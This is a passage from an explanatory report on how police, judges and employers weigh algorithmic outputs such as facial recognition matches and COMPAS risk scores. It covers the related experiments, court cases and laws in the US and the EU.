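If an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the nine fillers do, he would get about a tenth of the wrong picks, or 3.8%. A witness would then be about 18 times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one. But if the innocent suspect is the only close lookalike and gets all of the wrong picks, a witness is less than twice as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one.

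If the police start with a 10% chance that the suspect is guilty, a pick from the fair line-up should raise it to about 66%, while a pick from the lookalike's line-up should raise it only to about 16%. The lookalike example is extreme, since some wrong picks would probably still go to fillers. But a detective who treated the lookalike's line-up as fair would count the resemblance twice and be far too sure of the suspect's guilt.

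A witness who had met the thief could have added information that wasn't in the video, such as his height or his voice. But her memory of his face would still make her more likely to pick someone who looked like him.

### How a stated match changes people's comparisons

Howard and colleagues tested whether knowing someone else's decision changes how people compare faces. They recruited 376 volunteers and excluded 33 who failed a simple check with celebrity faces. The rest judged 12 difficult pairs of photos on a seven-point scale, from certain that the photos showed different people to certain that they showed the same person.

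One group saw only the photos. The others also saw a label with the decision of a computer or another person. Each pair of photos was labeled "same person" for half of these participants and "different people" for the other half, so the labels gave no information about the right answer.

| Label | Judged different people to be the same | Judged the same person to be the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
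| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |

The labels changed how similar two photos had to look before people called them a match (bias, in signal detection theory). They didn't make people significantly worse at telling matching pairs from other pairs (discrimination).

Labels from a computer and from a person had almost the same effect. Yet when Howard and colleagues asked separate groups, 18% said they didn't trust another human to identify a person, and 8% said this about a computer. As with other kinds of advice, people's stated trust in the source was a poor predictor of how much they used it.

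Without a label, participants were 3.7 times as likely to answer "same" when the photos showed the same person as when they didn't. After a "same person" label, they were 2.9 times as likely. A witness who knows about a match before agreeing with it therefore gives somewhat weaker support than one who reaches the same answer without knowing about it.

Police can influence a witness more strongly than a printed label did in this experiment. Kovera describes a study in which students saw a staged act of vandalism and later viewed a line-up that didn't include the vandal. When the instructions suggested that he was there, 78% picked someone, compared with 33% when the instructions said he might not be. The security contractor eventually heard that the thief might not be among the photos, but other research suggests that such a warning works less well after someone has hinted that he is.

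Hiding the match from the witness would remove this influence, but the lookalike would still be in the line-up.

Later experiments suggest that people rely more on the software when the comparison is hard. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that an algorithm's decisions influenced people more when masks covered part of the faces. A cap and deep shadows might have a similar effect, though the experiment didn't test that. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people also rely more on automation when they have little time. It describes an earlier experiment in which participants followed an invented algorithm's labels even after being told to ignore them.

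However, the same paper cites experiments in which people were more accurate with labels based on a real system's similarity scores than without help. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that face recognition systems can help people notice rare cases where two photos show different people, but can also bias their judgments.

These experiments resemble a passport check more than a police search. In a passport check, the software compares two given faces, while in a police search it picks the most similar face from millions. Good results in the first task don't show that a person can safely confirm a match from the second.

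### Is a match only a lead?

Police often answer criticism of facial recognition searches by saying that a match is only a lead. This argument has some force, because investigators follow weak leads all the time, including anonymous tips, and a weak lead does little harm if they check it properly before arresting anyone. Perritt, who opposes broad bans on the technology, argues in a law article that it can greatly improve the identification of criminals and reduce wrongful accusations.

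Perritt lists several ways police can follow up a match. They can look for fingerprints or DNA, find out who had the opportunity and a motive, or show witnesses a set of photos of the candidates. But the photo check depends on the same resemblance as the search, so it can't replace the others.

Using several candidates from the same search in one line-up would create another problem. If the police regard them all as possible suspects, there are no fillers (people known to be innocent), so the police can't tell from the witness's pick that they are guessing. This is true even though such a line-up seems fairer to each candidate, because everyone in it would look like the culprit.

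In Williams's case, the police did follow up on the lead, but with a line-up, which only gave them a second opinion about how similar the faces were. The bold warning on the report didn't prevent this, because a detective could believe that the line-up was the further investigation it called for.

Two other Detroit cases raise similar doubts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit* describes one of them, in which a 27-year-old man spent more than two days in jail in 2019 after a false match. The probe image was a distorted still that didn't clearly show the culprit's face.

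In the other case, which became public in 2023, police arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking and robbery when she was eight months pregnant. According to Biometric Update's *Black woman matched by facial recognition alleges police misconduct in lawsuit*, the facial recognition search returned an eight-year-old mugshot, and police put that photo in a line-up even though a recent licence photo was available.

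By then Detroit had stricter rules. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) quotes a police statement that, after Williams's arrest, the department introduced a facial recognition policy with three independent sign-offs. Extra reviewers can catch a careless comparison, but a close lookalike can mislead all of them if they look at the same two photos.

The ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* attributes every wrongful arrest involving the technology in Detroit to a line-up based only on a search result. These cases show that calling a match a lead isn't enough to prevent wrongful arrests if police can confirm it with a line-up alone. We can't tell from them how often matches lead to wrongful arrests, because people police correctly identify have little reason to sue.

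### Evidence that doesn't depend on the face

A phone's location records don't depend on what its owner looks like. Suppose a suspect has a 10% chance of being the thief after a facial recognition search. If his phone was near the shop at the time of the theft, and this is 80 times as likely for the thief as for an innocent lookalike, the chance rises to about 90%. If the phone was in another city, the chance should fall, though not to zero, because he could have left it with someone else.

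The factor of 80 would be much too high for someone who works next door to the shop. Investigators therefore have to ask how often they would find the same evidence about an innocent person. Learning that a suspect is male and about the right age adds almost nothing, because the search has already selected someone who looks like the man in the video.

Detroit agreed to new rules when it settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024. The city also paid him $300,000, as White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reported, but did not admit liability. The agreement attached to U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) includes these terms:

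- **Searches:** Police may use facial recognition to investigate only certain violent crimes and first-degree home invasion. The Shinola theft would not qualify.
- **Before a photo line-up:** A supervisor must make sure that independent, reliable evidence links the suspect to the crime. A match alone isn't enough.
- **During a photo line-up:** The witness must have seen the culprit in person and must not hear about the match. An officer who doesn't know which photo shows the suspect presents the photos one at a time.
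- **Before an arrest:** A match and a line-up identification together aren't enough. Police need further independent, reliable evidence.
- **Warrant requests:** Police must attach a report on the search. It must describe flaws in the probe image, and the search paperwork must also give the number and dates of any other photos of the suspect in the database.

The last rule would have drawn attention to Williams's current licence photo. The rule on arrests is probably the most important, because it applies even when police run a line-up carefully. The agreement also bars police from using photos from a facial recognition search in line-ups, but this would achieve little by itself, since another photo of the same man would probably look like the culprit too.

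The court can enforce the agreement for four years. Detroit also had to audit arrests and warrants that followed facial recognition leads between February 2017 and August 2023. If the audit found any that were based only on a match, or only on a match and a line-up, the police had to tell the prosecutor.

Maryland's 2024 statute also calls for independently obtained evidence. The effect of such rules depends on what police accept as independent. Detroit's new form, for example, lists "Witness Statements" among the kinds of evidence that can support an arrest. A neighbour's statement that the suspect tried to sell her a stolen watch could be independent of the match, but her opinion that he looks like the man in the video would not be.

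## Courts and laws that let an AI output count as one factor among several

Detroit police now need independent evidence before they can arrest someone based on a facial recognition match. Wisconsin has a looser rule for judges, who may consider a risk score at sentencing as long as it doesn't determine the sentence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court set this rule in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The rule relies on the other evidence to limit the score's influence.

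### The Loomis case

Prosecutors believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three charges, but the plea agreement allowed the judge to consider them.

Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with a COMPAS assessment. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate three risks from 1 to 10: misconduct before trial, any new offence and a new violent offence. It rated Loomis high risk on all three. The report also contained a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison.

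The prosecutor cited the scores anyway, and so did the judge, who ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

Loomis appealed, arguing that he couldn't check the score because the developer kept its method secret, that the score was based on the behaviour of a group, and that it took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. Judges may use COMPAS to find low-risk offenders who could avoid prison and to set the conditions of supervision. They may also use it to assess whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, but it may not be the determining factor. They may not use it to decide how severe a sentence should be.

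The court also required every background report with a COMPAS score to warn the judge that:

- the developer has relied on trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin
- some studies have raised the question of whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk
- such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

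The court thought these warnings would help judges give the score the right weight. But the warnings contain no figures, so a judge can't work out from them how much to doubt the score.

### What "not determinative" leaves open

The court assumed that judges would notice when a score didn't fit the rest of the case and discount it. It cited guidance from the state's corrections department, which expected staff to disagree with such assessments in about 10% of cases.

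Even if judges do this, a score with a small weight can still decide whether a defendant goes to prison when everything else is evenly balanced. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* quotes the law professor Christopher Slobogin, who said of the ruling that, all else being equal, a high score makes a minimum sentence much less likely, whatever the judge has been told.

The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because "other independent factors" supported the score. One of them, the seriousness of the crime, can justify a prison sentence but is weak evidence of whether he would offend again. His criminal history is relevant to that question, but COMPAS had also used his criminal file, so a judge who treats the history and the score as separate evidence will count the history twice.

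The sentencing judge later said he had used the score to corroborate his findings and would have imposed the same sentence without it. But he had already seen the score, so neither he nor the higher court could check that claim.

### How much judges follow risk scores

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, did make that check possible, though for pretrial release decisions and with a different tool. The Public Safety Assessment uses a person's age and criminal history to estimate the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime. Between 2017 and 2019, the judge saw the assessment in a random half of cases and had only the usual information in the rest.

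*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1,891 of these cases and found that the assessment had little effect on the judge's decisions or on how the defendants later behaved. A later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, found that the assessment didn't make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that following the algorithm alone would have made them less accurate. So there was no sign that the judge in this county should have given the assessment more weight.

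Elsewhere, judges may have given a score too little weight, as the poor record of overrides in Angelova and colleagues' bail study suggests. A rule that only stops judges from giving scores too much weight would not correct this.

Studies from other states also show judges departing from scores. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen) summarises evidence from Kentucky and Virginia, where risk assessments brought no large and lasting increase in releases before trial. Judges often overrode recommendations to release people and relied on the assessments less over time.

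In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac studied how judges in Virginia used risk scores in sentencing. Judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but they also departed from them in consistent ways, especially by being lenient with young defendants. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so the tool tends to score them as high risk, but many judges think youth makes a person less blameworthy. A judge can accept the prediction and still be right to give it little weight, because sentences have purposes other than preventing new crimes. Stevenson and Doleac detected no fall in imprisonment or reoffending.

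These results suggest that judges can resist a score, but Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023) found that recommendations strongly affected bail decisions in Kentucky. It compared cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they didn't. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, by Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, reports that a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in borderline cases.

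The findings are compatible, because a judge may overrule a recommendation whenever she has a firm view and follow it when she doesn't. Her rate of agreement could then be low even though the recommendation decided most of the close cases. The Loomis rule is supposed to stop a recommendation from deciding a case, but a high rate of overrides would make the rule look as if it were working.

### Laypeople with a score and a short profile

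Green and Chen tested the assumption behind Loomis more directly. They recruited 1,156 online workers to estimate the risk that defendants would miss court or be rearrested before trial, and 732 to estimate the risk that borrowers would default. Each participant read 40 short profiles of real people. Some saw only the profiles, and others also saw a statistical model's predictions, presented in one of five ways.

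On an accuracy scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.803 for defendants. People without it scored 0.750, and people who simply saw its prediction scored 0.774, which closed less than half of the gap with the model. Participants who made their own estimate before seeing the prediction did best, at 0.782. Those who learned the outcome after each case did no better than people without the model, apparently because many switched to extreme answers near 0% or 100%.

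Participants generally did not rely on the model more when its predictions were better. Green and Chen tested this for both tasks and all five presentations. Reliance rose with the quality of the predictions in one of the ten comparisons, fell in three and showed no clear relationship in six. They conclude that people can't reliably provide the check that the Wisconsin court expected of judges.

The experiment was a hard test, though, because the profiles contained only the facts that the model had already used, plus the defendants' race and sex. Participants therefore had almost no way to tell when the model was wrong. A judge has a better chance of noticing an error because she hears from lawyers and sees documents that no model has processed. Perhaps other factors can limit a score's influence in court only if they contain information the score left out.

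The extra facts did change the weight participants gave the score, but it was troubling that the weight varied with the defendant's race. When the model's prediction was higher than people's usual estimate, participants who saw it in its plainest form gave it a weight of 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white ones. The gap shrank from 0.38 to 0.07 among people who had first made their own estimate. Judges also see a defendant's race, and Green and Chen cite an analysis showing that judges in a Florida county punished Black defendants more than white ones for crossing into a higher risk category.

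### When it is costly to reject a recommendation

People may also give a score more weight because of what could happen to them if they reject it. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a judge who suffers extra personal consequences, which might be bad publicity, an audit or regret, if she goes against a recommendation and turns out to be wrong.

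Let J be the harm of jailing someone who would have caused no trouble, R the harm of releasing someone who then commits a crime, and D the judge's extra cost if she released him against a recommendation. She should jail a defendant if the probability of a crime is above this threshold:

- without the extra cost: J / (J + R)
- after a recommendation to jail, with the extra cost: J / (J + R + D)

If R is twice as large as J, the first threshold is 33%. If D is also as large as J, the second is 25%. Suppose a judge puts a defendant's risk at 30% after taking the recommendation into account. She would release him if she considered only R and J, but adding D leads her to jail him. The recommendation has therefore influenced her both as information and as a threat.

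A recommendation to release can have the opposite effect. If the judge would be embarrassed to have jailed a harmless person against that recommendation, her threshold for jailing rises, and she releases some people she would otherwise have jailed. This could explain Albright's result in borderline cases.

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that an algorithm should sometimes give no recommendation, especially when it is uncertain, so that the judge can act on what she knows without being penalized for it. Agarwal and colleagues gave similar advice for radiologists, but for a different reason. Uncertain predictions misled the radiologists even though they faced no penalty for rejecting them.

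Some courts instead make the score harder to reject by treating it as the normal outcome and requiring judges to justify any departure. Green and Chen imitated part of this by filling in the algorithm's prediction in advance, so participants had to change it if they disagreed. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who just saw the prediction. But changing the answer took only a click and nobody asked for a reason, so the experiment left out the burden that matters in the model. Requiring reasons could also lead judges to read meaning into irrelevant facts, as accountability did with Tetlock and Boettger's students.

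### Does the public blame judges who reject a score?

Legal scholars have worried that judges will follow algorithms to protect themselves from blame. They argue that if a released man kills someone, the judge will look reckless if the man's score was high but can blame the software if it was low. Ozer and colleagues tested whether the public reacts this way.

They described a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian in another accident. In some versions, the judge had decided alone. In others, an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended either probation or prison. In the first study, two national samples of 923 and 1,842 people rated how much they blamed the judge.

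People blamed the judge slightly more when he had received advice. Blame was about 9% higher when he had agreed with the algorithm and about 6% higher when he had overruled it. The source of the advice made no significant difference. In a second study with 1,423 people, the effects were in the same direction but no longer significant, so neither study found that following the algorithm protected the judge from blame.

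One reason may be that people expect a judge to rely on his own opinion. Those who thought he should have done so more blamed him more, and this view accounted for about 66% of the effect of agreeing with the algorithm on blame, although Ozer and colleagues warn that this kind of analysis is fragile. The exception was a minority with great trust in experts, who blamed the judge more for overruling the algorithm.

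This is good evidence against the claim that voters punish judges for rejecting a score. It is weaker evidence about how judges behave, because a judge acts on the reaction she expects, and she may worry more about a local newspaper or an election opponent than about the average citizen. The experiment also covered only mistakes in which the judge was too lenient. It did not include a case where someone went to prison needlessly because of a high score, a mistake the public would rarely hear about.

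### Three laws in which weight decides whether the rules apply

The Wisconsin court tried to limit the weight given to a score. Some laws cover a system only if its output carries enough weight in a decision, so that a minor aid doesn't trigger the same duties as a system that makes the decision.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. The city's rules apply if an employer relies on a tool's score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment. The employer must then have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool in advance.

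**The European Union.** The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions "based solely on automated processing". SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculates scores that banks use when deciding on loans. After a bank refused a woman a loan, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. Under SCHUFA's reading, the bureau could have said that it made no decision, and the bank could have said that a person made it.

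A 2024 Colorado law covered AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. It never took effect, and the governor signed its replacement on May 14, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

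The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers a system if it "materially influences" a decision. The output must both be a more than trivial ("non-de minimis") factor and affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. Incidental and clerical uses don't count.

Lawyers disagree about whether Colorado's new "non-de minimis" test is easier to meet than the old "substantial factor" test. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that it may be, since "non-de minimis" sounds like less than "substantial". ZwillGen and Byte Back (2026) consider the new test narrower. The definitions favour their view. Despite its name, a "substantial factor" in the 2024 law only had to assist the decision and be capable of altering the outcome, whereas the new law requires an actual effect.

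### One hiring formula under the three tests

A company with offices in New York, Hamburg and Denver might rank job applicants with the same formula everywhere. An outside supplier's AI score would count for 35% of the total, an interview for 45% and references for 20%. A manager would then offer the job to the applicant with the highest total.

A criterion's influence depends on how much its scores vary as well as on its percentage in the formula. Here the AI score will decide almost every ranking, even though the interview appears to matter most, because the AI scores are spread widely while the interviewers give nearly everyone between 76 and 86 points out of 100. For example, Anna gets 90 from the AI and 78 in the interview, Ben gets 50 and 86, and both score 80 on references. The interviewers strongly prefer Ben by their own standards, but Anna wins by 82.6 to 72.2.

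| Test | What matters | Likely result for this formula |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Whether the AI score outweighs every other criterion | Not covered, because the interview has a higher percentage |
| EU (SCHUFA) | Whether the employer draws strongly on the score | Probably covered, because the ranking nearly always follows the score |
| Colorado, 2024 law | Whether the score assists the decision and could alter the outcome | Covered, if the law had taken effect |
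| Colorado, 2026 law | Whether the score is more than trivial and affects the outcome | Covered from January 2027 |

Whether New York's law applies depends on how the company lists its criteria. If it recorded the interview as two criteria, communication and experience, with 22.5% each, the AI score would become the heaviest criterion and the law would apply, even though no applicant's total would change. The law would probably also apply if the company used the AI score to reject people before the interviews, because nothing else would count at that stage.

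The result for Hamburg is less certain than the table suggests. The SCHUFA case was about credit, and the court didn't say what counts as "strongly" or how to treat a score that feeds into a formula. The manager's role could matter more than the AI score's weight. If she always accepts the highest total without looking at the applications, the company may have made a fully automated decision even if the AI score contributed very little.

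Colorado's test is the hardest to avoid by adjusting the percentage weight given to an AI score. A score weighted at 10% could still meet the test if it changed who got the job. The drawback is that the law will cover many systems that seldom matter, including some that reviewers rightly give little weight.

The consequences differ too. In Denver, the company would have to tell applicants that it uses the system and, within 30 days of rejecting someone, describe the part the system played. The applicant could then ask to correct wrong personal data and, where commercially reasonable, have a person reconsider the decision. That reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, look at the original evidence and "not default to the system output". This last condition is hard to verify, as the Loomis rule is, because a reviewer who agrees with the system 97% of the time may be deferring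 to it, or the system may be right.

### Compliance and proof

Few employers in New York seem to have decided that the city's law applies to them. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had student investigators check 391 employers' websites for the required documents. They found bias audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others had broken the law, because an employer with no posted audit may not use an automated hiring tool, or may have concluded that its tool doesn't outweigh the other criteria. Outsiders can't see how much weight an employer gives each criterion.

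The city has also had trouble enforcing the law. In a 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

An inspector can read written weights, but where people weigh the evidence in their heads, the inspector would have to rely on their own accounts, which are poor evidence. In Kennedy and colleagues' survey of police and legal professionals, 79% gave less than half of the weight to the advice they saw when they forecast reoffending. That fits the idea that people limit the influence of outside advice. But one participant who called algorithms unreliable about human behaviour changed every forecast to match the algorithm's. Another, who said "I trusted all of it", gave the advice less weight than average. Judges made up under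 3% of the sample, so the survey can't show whether they describe their own weighing more accurately.

Records of decisions are more objective, but high agreement with a score doesn't prove that the score influenced the decisions. Suppose a company rejects 95% of applicants with low AI scores. If its managers would have rejected 85% of them without seeing the scores, the scores changed the result for only about 10 in 100. The same doubt applies to the German court's finding about loans, because a person with a poor credit score may also have a low income that the bank can see.

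To measure the score's influence, the company could hide it from managers in a random sample of cases and compare their decisions, as the Dane County trial did with a judge. It could also give reviewers old cases with outputs it knows are wrong, to see whether they default to the system. Colorado's new law requires neither test. Companies must keep for three years the records needed to show that they complied, but the law's examples, such as version numbers and change logs, don't show how much weight an output received. The state's attorney general has until January 1, 2027 to adopt rules on what companies must disclose, and these may include standards for describing the part a system played in a decision.
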